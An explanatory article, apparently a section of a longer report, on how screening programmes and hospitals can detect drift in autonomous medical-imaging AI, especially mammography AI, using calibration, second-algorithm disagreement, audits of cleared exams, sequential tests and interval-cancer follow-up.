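If the AI's scores were exact probabilities of disease, a hospital could estimate missed cancers without any labels. An exam with a probability of 0.001 has a one in 1,000 chance of being a miss if the AI clears it, so the hospital would only need to add up the probabilities:

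$$\text{expected misses} = \sum_{\text{cleared exams}} p_i, \qquad \text{expected sensitivity} = \frac{\sum_{\text{flagged exams}} p_i}{\sum_{\text{all exams}} p_i}.$$

In the invented programme from the first section, the probabilities for the 6,000 cleared exams would average about 0.00067 and add up to about 4, the correct number of missed cancers.

This works only if the AI is well calibrated, meaning that among exams with a predicted probability of 0.8, 80% really have the disease. Most products' scores are not probabilities, so the hospital has to convert them using labelled exams from shadow operation. The conversion is least certain for low scores, where AITIC found only 11 cancers in nearly 20,000 exams. The conversion can also go out of date. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of seven models that predict kidney injury. Over nine years, the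 models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their probabilities drifted away from the true rates.

The worst failure comes when the AI gives a diseased exam a score close to zero. In the earlier example of an AI that stops recognising one type of tumour, 19 of the 76 cancers it used to flag would get probabilities near zero. These add almost nothing to the sum, so the estimate stays at about 4 missed cancers when the true number is 23.

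A simpler method ignores the probabilities and tracks only how decisive the scores are. Guan and Zhou took the distance of each score from 0.5, doubled it and averaged the results, so a score of 0.9 counts as 0.8 and a score of 0.53 as 0.06. The average fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where the AI failed and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the one where it improved. This method worked better than the image tests. But the 40 batches came from only two new hospitals, so the experiment provides only two comparisons. Another limitation is that half of the patches contained tumour.

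In screening, an AI that lowers every score will seem more certain about most women, because their scores move further below the threshold. In St. Gallen, the typical score was further below the threshold on Philips machines than on Siemens machines, yet the AI missed a much larger share of the cancers on the Philips machines.

Badea and colleagues also found that the usefulness of a score signal depends on the kind of error. The change in the average predicted probability best predicted how much less accurate the probabilities had become, with less than half the error of a simple guess based on other kinds of image change. But it predicted falls in AUC less accurately than such a guess. The team trained a separate model to predict the AI's error on each image from its scores, but it explained only 6% to 8% of the variation, and they consider it too weak to be a fair test of that approach.

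### Comparing the AI with other algorithms

Because an AI's own scores can't reveal a cancer that it misses with high confidence, a hospital might run a second algorithm that makes different mistakes. Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *New Epochs in AI Supervision*, proposed a measure called predictive divergence, which compares the AI's predictions with those of two other models using the Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergences. If the AI gives an X-ray a 10% chance of disease and a second model gives it 60%, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.21. If the second model gives 12%, it is below 0.001. The team also compared current predictions with a moving average of past ones, but this method can miss a slow decline. They tested both methods on old chest X-rays from a single clinic.

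The most detailed test of this idea comes from Stanford. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) monitored an FDA-cleared product that detects brain bleeds on CT scans. They trained five neural networks of different designs for the same task, on up to 18,370 scans from a public collection, and counted how many of the five agreed with the product on each scan. Hospitals can use the method on commercial software because it needs no access to the product's inner workings, but it does need labelled training scans for each new task.

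The test used 2,919 scans, 1,315 of them with bleeding. The product missed 532 of these bleeds, and for 117 of them all five networks also classified the scan as normal. Most of these 117 errors involved extremely faint bleeds or features that look like something else. The monitor therefore gave no warning for more than a fifth of the misses, and full agreement on such a scan would give a false sense of safety.

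The team then estimated what would happen if a radiologist checked every scan on which the networks contradicted the product. If the product had called a scan normal, all five networks had to disagree to trigger an alert. The team assumed the radiologist would always be right and recalculated the results for different proportions of patients with bleeding.

| Share of scans with bleeding | Relative gain in accuracy from alerts on normal calls | False alarms |
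|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

Alerts on scans the product had flagged were worthwhile at every prevalence of bleeding. At 5% prevalence, they improved accuracy by 38%, with false alarms on 0.14% of scans. For normal calls, the gain shrank as bleeding became rarer, and at 5% the false alarms were more than three times as large as the gain. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), concludes that at low prevalence false alarms on normal calls often outweigh the improvement. This matters for autonomous reading because every exam the AI clears is a normal call, and disease is much rarer than 5% in screening.

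However, the comparison gives a needless check the same weight as a missed bleed. At 5%, the product would miss about 200 bleeds in 10,000 scans, and the alerts would catch roughly 40 of them while prompting about 140 needless checks. Many hospitals would accept that. The tradeoff is worse in mammography. If a similar monitor also caught a fifth of the misses among AITIC's cleared exams, it would find about one cancer per 10,000 cleared exams and prompt around 150 needless checks. Reading the flagged exams would still find far more cancers per exam than reading cleared exams at random, so disagreement is more promising as a way to choose exams for an audit than as an alert on every exam.

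The Stanford networks' performance also depended on the mix of patients they had trained on. About 41% of the training scans showed bleeding, and larger training sets generally made the monitor better. But when only 5% of the test scans showed bleeding, small networks trained on 918 scans did best, possibly because the larger ones had adapted too closely to a high rate of disease. A monitor for cleared exams therefore has to be tested at the disease prevalence of the hospital that uses it. The policy brief also reports that performance differed by sex, age and race.

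Fang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could detect drift by tracking agreement over weeks or months, but they did not test this. A fall in agreement would be a reason to investigate, although the cause could be the monitor and not the product. Steady agreement is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because a scanner upgrade could lower the scores of all six algorithms at once.

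## Auditing samples of exams the AI has cleared

To count the cancers an AI misses, somebody has to look at exams it has cleared. In an audit, radiologists read a sample of these exams as if they were new, and the hospital uses the results to estimate how many misses the unread exams contain. A prompt audit also helps the patients in the sample, because the hospital can still call back anyone whose disease the AI missed.

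Ordinary audits of imaging AI don't include reading a sample of the exams the AI has cleared. RCR's monitoring guidance includes a worked example for an AI that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. In the simple version of the audit, staff review only the exams the AI flagged, which reveals false alarms but not misses. In the thorough version, they compare the AI's output with radiologists' reports, which isn't possible for cleared exams that no radiologist has read. RCR leaves the frequency of audits, the sample size and the thresholds for action to each hospital.

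### A purely random sample

In the simplest design, every cleared exam has the same chance of selection. By the same reasoning as for the baseline, if auditors read 5,000 exams and find no misses, the hospital can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 6 per 10,000. That limit is close to the rate in the AITIC trial.

When disease is rare, an AI can have a low miss rate despite poor sensitivity. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes 346 chest X-rays from an emergency department, of which 4 showed a collapsed lung. The AI missed one of the four, although 99.7% of its normal calls were correct. Audit results are therefore more informative when expressed as sensitivity. In the invented programme from the first section, a miss rate of 6 per 10,000 implies a sensitivity of 95.5%, and 12 per 10,000 implies 91.3%.

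Detecting such a doubling takes a much larger sample. Suppose the hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise (a one-sided 5% test with 80% power). If *r*₀ is the baseline miss rate and *r*₁ the higher one, the number of exams it has to audit is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{r_0(1-r_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{r_1(1-r_1)}}{r_1 - r_0}\right)^2.$$

For a rise from 6 to 12 per 10,000, *n* is about 13,400. A sample of that size contains 8 misses on average at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and the hospital would raise the alarm at 13. (Misses come in whole numbers, so the exact chances are about 6.5% for a false alarm and 81% for detection.)

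The same rule of thumb works at other miss rates. To detect a doubling, the audit has to include enough exams to contain about 8 misses at the baseline rate. Storey and colleagues' shadow operation on chest X-rays had 25 misses per 10,000 cleared exams, so about 3,200 exams would be enough. Larger increases can be detected with fewer exams. If the miss rate rises tenfold, from 6 to 60 per 10,000, a sample of 500 exams has an 80% chance of containing at least two misses, compared with 4% at the old rate.

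These figures assume auditors spot every miss. In Aberdeen, the first reader flagged 86% of the cancers that screening found. If auditors do equally well, the hospital needs about 15,600 exams instead of 13,400. But the cancers an AI clears are probably harder to spot than average. In AITIC, only one of the two standard readers had spotted the cancer in 10 of the 11 misses, so a single auditor would have caught about 6 of the 11. At that rate, the hospital needs about 24,500 exams. On chest X-rays, auditors are more likely to catch critical abnormalities than others. In the Danish study *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, the original reports identified 93.5% of the critical abnormalities, compared with 72.3% of all abnormal X-rays.

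### How long an audit takes

The table compares an audit of 15,600 mammograms in two hypothetical programmes, assuming an auditor needs one minute per exam. The AI clears 1,000 exams a month in the small programme and 50,000 in the large one. The last column shows how many extra cancers the AI would have cleared by the end of the audit if its miss rate doubled on the first day.

| Share of cleared exams audited | Small programme | Large programme | Extra cancers cleared by then |
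|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 hour a month for 26 years | 42 hours a month for 6 months | 190 |
| 20% | 3 hours a month for 6.5 years | 167 hours a month for 7 weeks | 47 |
| 100% | 17 hours a month for 16 months | 833 hours a month for 10 days | 9 |

The small programme can't detect a doubling within a year even if radiologists go back to reading every exam. The number of extra missed cancers is the same for both programmes because it depends only on the share of exams that auditors read. If 50 small programmes pooled their audits at 5%, they would finish in six months instead of 26 years, with about four extra missed cancers each. Pooling helps only with a fault that affects all of them, such as a bad software version. A fault in one hospital's scanner would barely change the pooled rate.

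Chest X-ray departments need to audit fewer exams, but their AI also clears fewer. At Storey and colleagues' five sites, the AI cleared 12,422 exams in a year, so a 5% audit would take about five years to reach 3,200 exams. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the average share of X-rays that an AI can clear at 42.3%, about twice the share at those sites. Clearing that share would shorten the audit to about two and a half years, if the AI's miss rate stayed the same.

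### Sampling fractions in use

The largest audit of this kind checks human readers. HLH, a company that reports about 85% of the CT scans in England's lung cancer screening programme, takes a random 5% of negative scans from every site and every reader and has other radiologists read them again. *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* (Babar, Selby et al., 2026) reports that the company chose 5% to match an earlier trial in Yorkshire and because it adds little work. That trial's protocol, *Yorkshire Lung Screening Trial (YLST)*, specifies about 5%. *The Yorkshire Kidney Screening Trial (YKST)*, a related study of abdominal scans, uses 10%.

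A 5% audit is enough to detect a doubling of the error rate across lung screening as a whole. The Yorkshire auditors judged about 1% of negative scans unsatisfactory, and detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 800 audited scans. HLH reports over 40,000 scans a month, so its audit probably covers 800 within a few weeks. But 136 readers share the work, and at roughly 15 audited scans per reader per month, a doubling in one reader's error rate could go unnoticed for more than four years. If one AI makes all the normal calls, a hospital can use the whole audit to measure a single error rate, unless it is looking for a fault on one scanner.

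A Mayo Clinic laboratory in Minnesota uses AI to look for leftover leukaemia cells in blood and bone marrow samples, though a person still reviews every result. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* (Seheult, Otteson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the laboratory calculated its audit sample size using acceptance sampling, a method from factory inspection. The laboratory reports about 444 negative cases every six months. If senior staff re-read 84 of them and found at most one error, the laboratory could be 95% confident that at least 95% of the negatives were correct. They found one error in the first six months, so the laboratory passed.

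The method would work for imaging, but the 95% standard is too lax. It allows up to 500 errors per 10,000 exams the AI clears. In the hypothetical screening programme, only 80 women in 10,000 have cancer, so an AI that cleared every exam would pass.

For autonomous chest X-ray reporting, Oxipit mentions "periodic audit updates" after ChestLink starts to report alone, but doesn't say how many exams they cover.

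### Reading more of the exams that are likely to be misses

Auditors find more misses per hour with enriched sampling, which means concentrating on exams where misses are more likely. These include exams that scored just below the threshold, exams from a new scanner, and exams on which a second algorithm disagrees with the AI. The resulting sample doesn't represent all cleared exams, so the hospital has to correct for this afterwards.

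The correction is to weight each miss by the inverse of its exam's chance of selection. If π is that chance, then

$$\text{estimated misses} = \sum_{\text{misses found}} \frac{1}{\pi}.$$

If auditors read 40% of the exams in some group, each miss they find there counts as 1/0.4, or 2.5 misses.

Suppose the AI has cleared 100,000 exams containing 60 misses, and 48 of these are in the top-scoring tenth, the 10,000 exams closest to the threshold. A random audit of 5,000 exams would find 3 misses on average. If auditors instead read 4,000 exams from the top tenth and 1,000 from the other 90,000, they would find about 19. They would then count each miss found in the top tenth as 2.5 and each miss found elsewhere as 90, so the estimated total would still average 60.

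The table compares four ways of choosing the 5,000 exams. The last column shows what happens if drift then adds 60 misses among the low-scoring exams, for instance because the AI stops recognising one type of tumour.

| Exams audited | Misses found on average | Standard error of the estimated total | Extra misses found after the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 at random | 3 | 34 | 3 |
| 4,000 from the top tenth, 1,000 from the rest | 19 | 34 | 0.7 |
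| 2,000 from the top tenth, 3,000 from the rest | 10 | 23 | 2 |
| 5,000 from the top tenth | 24 | no valid estimate | 0 |

The 4,000/1,000 audit finds six times as many misses as the random audit, but its estimate of total misses is no more precise. Usually the 1,000 low-scoring exams contain no miss, and the estimate is about 48. About one time in eight they contain one, and the estimate jumps to about 138. A better split makes each group's share of the sample proportional to its size times the square root of its miss rate, which here gives 2,000 high-scoring and 3,000 low-scoring exams. That audit is as precise as a random audit of 10,000 exams.

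An audit that samples mostly from the highest-scoring tenth of cleared exams is still the best way to detect a common fault, a slight drop in all the scores. Suppose a scanner upgrade causes such a drop and misses in that tenth double from 48 to 96. Auditors reading 4,000 of those exams would then find about 38 misses instead of 19, an increase that would almost never happen by chance.

But such an audit can hardly detect the drift in the last column. The 60 new misses double the AI's miss rate, but the 4,000/1,000 audit would probably find none of them. A hospital that audited only near the threshold would keep finding the same number of misses despite this drift, so every audit has to include a random sample of the low-scoring exams. The hospital should also count misses in the two groups separately. In the 2,000/3,000 audit, an alarm at two or more misses among the low-scoring exams would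 detect this drift 69% of the time, with a false alarm in 6% of audits.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* shows the same limitation in an audit of human radiologists. Software compared 25,104 chest X-rays from two hospitals with the radiologists' reports and found 5,289 disagreements. An outside radiologist reviewed these and judged that 47 contained an important missed finding, of which the hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35. That is one confirmed miss for every 151 exams read, a far higher rate than random reading would give. But the other 19,815 X-rays had no chance of being selected, so weighting can't show how many misses they contained, and 35 is only a minimum.

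Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested how much enrichment helps. Their method divides the cases into groups and samples each group in proportion to its size. Within each group, it favours the cases the model is most likely to have got wrong. A hospital could use scanners as the groups, so that the audit covers every scanner while radiologists read more of the exams near the threshold.

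Tests on six datasets compared the method with random sampling. On one set of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way gave an estimate as precise as about 900 random ones would. On a breast cancer dataset, favouring likely errors without grouping the cases did slightly worse than random sampling, because the scores predicted errors poorly. Adding the groups made it about 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling. On another set of digits, though, the ungrouped method did better than the grouped one. The models in these tests got between 0.4% and 19% of cases wrong, whereas AITIC's AI missed a cancer in about 0.06% of cleared exams, so the gains may not carry over to screening.

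Enrichment also can't make up for the small number of exams from a single new scanner. If the scanner takes 250 mammograms a week and the AI clears 60% of them, it would take auditors more than three weeks to reach the 500 exams needed to detect a tenfold rise in misses, even if they read every cleared exam. In the first weeks, the hospital should rely on charts of the normal-call rate and on shadow operation.

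### Checking the results every month

A hospital that audits continuously will want to look at the results before the sample is complete. But if it tests each month's results separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

A sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows for this. The hospital keeps a running score. If *X* is the number of misses found so far and *n* the number of exams audited, then

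$$\text{score} = X \ln\frac{r_1}{r_0} - n\,(r_1 - r_0).$$

To detect a rise from 6 to 12 misses per 10,000 exams, the hospital keeps a score that goes up by 0.69 with each miss and down by 0.6 with every 1,000 exams audited. It raises the alarm if the score reaches 2.77 and concludes that the rate has not doubled if the score falls to −1.56. These limits come from the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power as before. Eight misses in the first 4,600 exams would raise the alarm, and 2,600 exams with no miss would end the test without one. On average, the test needs roughly 7,000 to 9,000 exams instead of 13,400, and the hospital can check the score after every exam without adding false alarms. If the hospital never lets the score fall below zero and keeps auditing, the test becomes a CUSUM chart of misses.

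The size of the audit also depends on what the hospital compares the new miss rate with. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that hospitals should treat monitoring as formal tests with stated error rates. They distinguish testing whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerated amount since deployment from testing whether it has fallen below a fixed minimum. They also cite a finding that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for post-deployment surveillance.

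Telling a miss rate of 6 per 10,000 from one of 12 takes 13,400 exams if the hospital compares its audit with a fixed limit or a baseline it knows exactly. If the baseline comes from an earlier audit, it has its own random error, and the hospital needs about 31,000 exams in each period. Few hospitals could read that many before handover, so it is more practical to use a fixed limit that the hospital chooses in advance and can defend.

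Both of Dolin and colleagues' tests assume that the AI is still good enough unless the audit shows otherwise. If a hospital audits only 100 exams a year, its AI will almost always pass. Under the Mayo Clinic's plan, the laboratory passes only if its sample is large enough, and has few enough errors, to show that it meets the standard. If a screening programme wanted 95% confidence that its miss rate was below 12 per 10,000, and the true rate was 6, it would need to audit about 16,700 exams for an 80% chance of showing it. That is more than the 13,400 needed to raise an alarm, but a hospital can't pass this test by auditing fewer exams.

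Dolin and colleagues recommend reducing the number of labels needed through repeated looks at the data and active labelling, in which an algorithm chooses the cases likely to be most informative, such as those on which several models disagree. They cite work showing that a test can remain valid with cases chosen this way. They expect models to underperform on uncertain cases, but an AI can also miss a tumour by confidently scoring it near zero. They suggest that a varied sample may work better than one focused on uncertain cases for estimating how common a condition is, and they treat the shortage of labels as an open problem.

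### What the auditors should know

An auditor who knows that the AI has cleared an exam may look less carefully, as a radiologist may when shown a "normal" draft report. Babar and colleagues describe HLH's second reading as blinded, but the second readers see the original report and the category that the first reader gave the scan. Only the panel that settles disagreements works without seeing the auditor's opinion. The high agreement between HLH's readers may therefore partly reflect deference to the first report. At the Mayo Clinic, the three people who re-read the negative cases had not taken part in the original review, so they had no decision of their own to defend, but knowing the result could still have influenced them.

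A screening programme can audit cleared exams by mixing a sample of them into the radiologists' ordinary reading list. In the hypothetical programme, radiologists read 4,000 flagged exams for every 10,000 women. If the software added 300 of the 6,000 cleared exams (5%) to the list, radiologists would have no reason to treat them differently. They could recognise the cleared exams, however, if the software sorted the list by score or marked suspicious regions on the flagged exams, because a cleared exam would be at the bottom or have no marks. The programme would therefore have to shuffle the list and hide the marks until the radiologist had recorded an opinion.

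Hiding the exams this way also keeps auditors alert. An auditor who reads only cleared exams would see about 6 missed cancers per 10,000 exams, and people tend to overlook things they almost never see. In the mixed list, almost 2% of the exams show cancer. Where a mixed list isn't possible, the hospital can add exams with known disease to the audit, much as airports project images of fake weapons into baggage scans.

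Seeded exams also show what share of misses the auditors overlook. If the auditors find 43 of 50, their detection rate is 86%, and the hospital should divide the number of real misses they found by 0.86. With 50 seeded exams, the true detection rate could be from about 74% to 93%. With 200 seeded exams and the same 86%, the range narrows to about 81% to 90%.

The choice of seeded exams matters more than their number. Cancers that the AI flagged would be too easy to find, making auditors appear better at catching the AI's misses than they are. Exams that the AI missed in shadow operation are closer to what auditors need to find, which is a good reason to keep copies at handover. They are still somewhat too easy, because a radiologist spotted each one. The images also need to look current, since auditors may recognise exams from a scanner that the hospital has replaced. The software has to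 exclude seeded exams from the miss count and prevent them from triggering letters to patients.

### Settling disagreements

Most of the exams that auditors question will turn out to be normal. The Aberdeen programme called back 5% of the women it screened. If auditors questioned cleared exams at the same rate, they would raise 250 queries in 5,000 exams that contain about 3 misses. The true number of queries should be lower, because cleared exams look more normal than average, but the hospital still needs somebody to sort through them and has to decide which women to call back for further tests.

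This makes the raw disagreement rate a poor warning sign for cleared exams. RCR suggests a review if, for example, the AI–human disagreement rate rises from 3% to 8% between two audits, which is sensible for a common finding. But if auditors question 5% of cleared mammograms and the AI's misses double from 6 to 12 per 10,000, the disagreement rate rises only to about 5.06%. A new auditor with a slightly lower threshold for concern would raise it far more. When misses are this rare, a hospital needs experts to settle every case, although RCR says this may not be necessary if the hospital is looking only for change over time and uses the same method each time.

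HLH's procedure is a reasonable model for settling possible misses. The auditor grades each scan as satisfactory, satisfactory with learning points, or unsatisfactory. Any scan with one of the lower two grades goes to a panel of radiologists with at least four years of lung screening experience, who don't see the auditor's opinion or each other's. If the panel agrees that the finding needs action, HLH informs the site. In the double-reading study of chest X-rays, a similar final review removed 12 of the 47 misses that the outside radiologist had identified.

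HLH sends the panel only scans that an auditor has questioned, so panel members know that a colleague saw something, and nobody checks the scans that a careless auditor approved. Adding some approved scans and a few seeded ones to the panel's list would address both problems.

If the panel calls a woman back, further tests or a biopsy will show whether the AI missed a cancer. If it does not, the panel's decision is the only label until a later diagnosis confirms or contradicts it. The hospital should record these two kinds of label separately and keep the original readings. The readings are also useful for retraining because the AI did not choose which findings a radiologist would see.

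## Using interval cancers as a delayed check

If a cancer that auditors overlook keeps growing, it eventually causes symptoms or shows up at the next screen. Screening programmes already use interval cancers to judge their human readers, and they can also use them to judge an AI that clears exams. However, the results take years, and most interval cancers are not caused by reading errors.

### Matching screening records to a cancer registry

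Screening staff often don't hear about an interval cancer, because the woman goes to her own doctor with a lump and a different hospital treats her. To find these cases, staff compare the screening records with a cancer registry, which collects every cancer diagnosis in a region or country.

HSE's *Measuring our rate of interval breast cancers* (2025) describes how Ireland's health service measures its interval cancer rate. The screening programme sent the national registry the details of women it had screened in 2017 and 2018. The registry looked for breast cancer diagnoses among the women whose screening had found no cancer, covering the 24 months after their mammogram. The programme then calculated the rates, and the registry checked them.

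The count of interval cancers depends on how complete the registry is. In Spain, according to *Tumor phenotype and breast density in distinct categories of interval cancer*, only four of the five regions studied had registries that covered the whole population, so the researchers added hospital discharge records.

Programmes also define interval cancers differently. Ireland and Norway follow women for 24 months and Britain for three years. England counts only invasive cancers, while Norway includes those still confined to the milk ducts. Partly for these reasons, published rates range from 7.0 to 49.3 per 10,000 screens, according to *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017). The paper recommends using interval cancer rates mainly to follow a single programme over time.

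A programme that wants to detect drift should therefore compare its interval cancer rate with its own past rate rather than with an official target. Ireland's target for the first year after a screen is fewer than 7.5 cancers per 10,000 women, and its rate is between 4 and 5, so the rate could rise by half and still meet the target.

### Looking again at the earlier mammogram

After a programme finds an interval cancer, radiologists compare the screening mammogram with the one taken at diagnosis and sort the case into one of four groups. The shares below come from a Spanish review of 948 interval cancers that Houssami and Hunter summarise.

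| What the reviewers see | Usual name | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing at screening, a visible cancer at diagnosis | True interval cancer | 48.0% |
| Subtle signs at screening, visible in hindsight | Minimal signs | 17.5% |
| Clear signs at screening | Missed cancer, or false negative | 23.6% |
| Nothing on either mammogram | Occult cancer | 10.9% |

Only the missed cancers are clearly reading errors. A true interval cancer may have been too small to see at screening, or may not have existed yet. An occult cancer doesn't show on a mammogram, so neither a human reader nor an AI could be expected to find it.

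The share of interval cancers counted as reading errors depends heavily on the reviewers. *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2020) states that of every 100 interval cancers reviewed in England, 80 followed a normal mammogram, 13 were cancers that most readers would have missed, and 7 were cancers that most would have caught. The difference between England's 7% and Spain's 23.6% probably reflects where the reviewers drew the line more than how well the readers performed. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which the share ranged from 4% to 40%.

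Reviewers who know where a tumour was found tend to see it on the earlier mammogram too. To limit this, the two radiologists in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* looked at the screening mammogram before the later one. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) mixed 90 normal mammograms into the set that three radiologists read. The radiologists judged that 37 of 119 interval cancers (31%) had potentially been missed. The team couldn't use the four standard groups because they had no mammograms from the time of diagnosis. In England, staff should record such cases as unclassifiable, according to the flowchart *Breast screening* (2024).

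The screening AI can't do this sorting, because if it gave an exam a low score at screening, the same version will give it the same score again. A different AI might help, but Moshina and colleagues' results with Transpara 2.1 are not reassuring. Three radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers from Norway and called 8 of them clear misses. Transpara marked the right spot in 5 of the 8, gave one a low-risk score, and marked the wrong place in the other two. So even a programme whose radiologists have stopped reading routine exams needs them to work out which interval cancers the AI should have caught.

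### How the miss rate depends on what counts

After recalibration in Aberdeen, Mia would have cleared 39,548 of the 45,444 exams that Kheiron had not used for calibration. Screening had found cancer in 26 of the women Mia would have cleared, a miss rate of 6.6 per 10,000 cleared exams. But 138 women in this set later developed interval cancers, and Mia would have cleared 91 of them. Counting interval cancers raises the number of misses to 117 and the miss rate to 29.6 per 10,000, and lowers sensitivity from 91.4% to 73.5%.

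The denominators need a small correction because the set contained too few screen-detected cancers. Removing the calibration exams took out 147 of the 450 screen-detected cancers but only 18 of the 156 interval cancers. If Mia had made errors at the same rate on the full set, the two miss rates would be about 8 and 29 per 10,000.

Few of the 91 interval cancers look like errors. Reviewers found no sign of cancer on the screening mammogram in 41, and 7 were occult. Another 10 were visible in hindsight, and none was clearly visible. The pandemic delayed the review of the remaining 33, so some of those may turn out to be clear misses.

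Two larger studies show a similar gap. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system* (2025), Hovda, Larsen and colleagues ran version 2.8 of Vara's AI on Norwegian exams from 2004 to 2021 and looked at the 70% of exams with the lowest scores. The figures for Google's AI are derived from Kelly and colleagues' British data.

| AI and country | Exams cleared | Screen-detected cancers among them | Interval cancers among them | Miss rate per 10,000, screen-detected only | Miss rate per 10,000, both |
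|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, Scotland | 39,548 | 26 | 91 | 6.6 | 29.6 |
| Google, England | about 108,400 | 76 | 252 | 7.0 | 30 |
| Vara, Norway | about 712,000 | 107 | 625 | 1.5 | 10.3 |

The Norwegian rates are lower partly because Norway screens every two years instead of three, and partly because the other two AIs cleared about 87% and 93% of exams.

Of the two miss rates, the one for screen-detected cancers alone is the better estimate of the detection a programme would lose by letting the AI clear exams, because radiologists had also cleared every woman who developed an interval cancer. In Norway, that loss would have lowered the whole programme's sensitivity only from 76.7% to 75.3%. But after handover, a cancer that a radiologist would have caught ends up among the interval cancers or the next round's cancers, so the programme can compare results before and after handover fairly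 only if it uses the miss rate that includes interval cancers.

The programme would also not necessarily have found an interval cancer that the AI flagged. Mia flagged 47 of the 138 interval cancers, but it flagged 13.0% of all the women, so it would have flagged about 18 of these cancers by chance. Radiologists would still have had to recognise a cancer that they had already looked at and dismissed.

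### What the MASAI trial measured

The strongest evidence on interval cancers with AI comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports the final results and was published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The results cover 105,915 women, of whom 53,043 had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had standard reading by two radiologists.

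In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every exam. The AI's score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the AI marked suspicious regions for them. The trial therefore doesn't measure what happens when an AI clears exams alone.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
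| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers other than luminal A, the subtype with the best outlook | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 20%, so the trial met its goal. The trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes a rise of up to 18%. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI, with a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The differences in cancer size and subtype also favored AI, but they are based on small counts.

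Sensitivity was higher with AI across age groups and breast densities. In extremely dense breasts, it was 71.1% with AI and 60% without (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). Sensitivity was higher for invasive cancers but not for cancers confined to the ducts.

Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, not from fewer interval cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 80 more cancers with AI than without (340 against 260), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screen, and some might never have caused symptoms. A programme that tracks only sensitivity could therefore see it rise because radiologists were finding more harmless cancers, even while the AI was clearing a larger number of dangerous ones.

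### How large a rise a programme could notice

At the rate of 1.76 per 1,000 in MASAI's control group, a programme that screens 50,000 women would have about 88 interval cancers. That count varies by chance with a standard deviation of √88, or about 9. A 25% rise would add 22 cases, a little over two standard deviations, but a 10% rise would add only about 9, too few to distinguish from chance.

Suppose the programme raises an alarm at 104 cases, which gives a false alarm about 5% of the time. The last column shows how many women it would have to screen for an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

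| Rise in interval cancers | Extra cases per 50,000 women | Chance of an alarm with 50,000 women | Women needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 25% | 363,000 |
| 25% | 22 | 73% | 61,000 |
| 50% | 44 | 99% | 16,000 |

As with an audit, if the programme has to measure its old interval cancer rate on a similar number of women, it needs about twice as many women in each period to detect a 25% rise as it would if it already knew that rate. The MASAI trial had about 53,000 women in each group, and its results were compatible with an 18% rise.

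A serious fault in the AI may cause only a small rise in interval cancers. In the invented programme from the first section, the AI misses 4 cancers per 10,000 women. If its misses double, it will miss 20 more cancers per 50,000 women. If all 20 were diagnosed before the next screen, interval cancers would rise by 23%. If half were, the rise would be 11%, and the programme would probably not notice the fault.

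### How long the signal takes

Suppose the invented programme screens 50,000 women a year and its AI starts missing twice as many cancers on 1 January. The programme needs a full year of exams to collect the 88 cases. It must then wait for the last of those women to reach the end of her screening interval, and for the registry to record and match the diagnoses. If the registry work takes another year, the result arrives four years after the fault began with two-yearly screening, or five years with three-yearly screening. The AI clears 30,000 exams a year, so by then it will have cleared 120,000 or 150,000 exams and missed 80 or 100 extra cancers.

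Real programmes can be slower. In June 2025, Ireland published the interval cancer rate for women screened in 2017 and 2018, more than eight years after the first of those mammograms. In a programme the size of the invented one, a fault that began in January 2017 could have affected about 250,000 cleared exams by then. In Australia, AIHW's *Latest BreastScreen Australia performance indicator results* gives recall rates for 2023, but its interval cancer rates are for women screened from 2018 to 2020. AIHW's *Performance indicator 6b* explains that the agency pools three years of data because there are so few cases.

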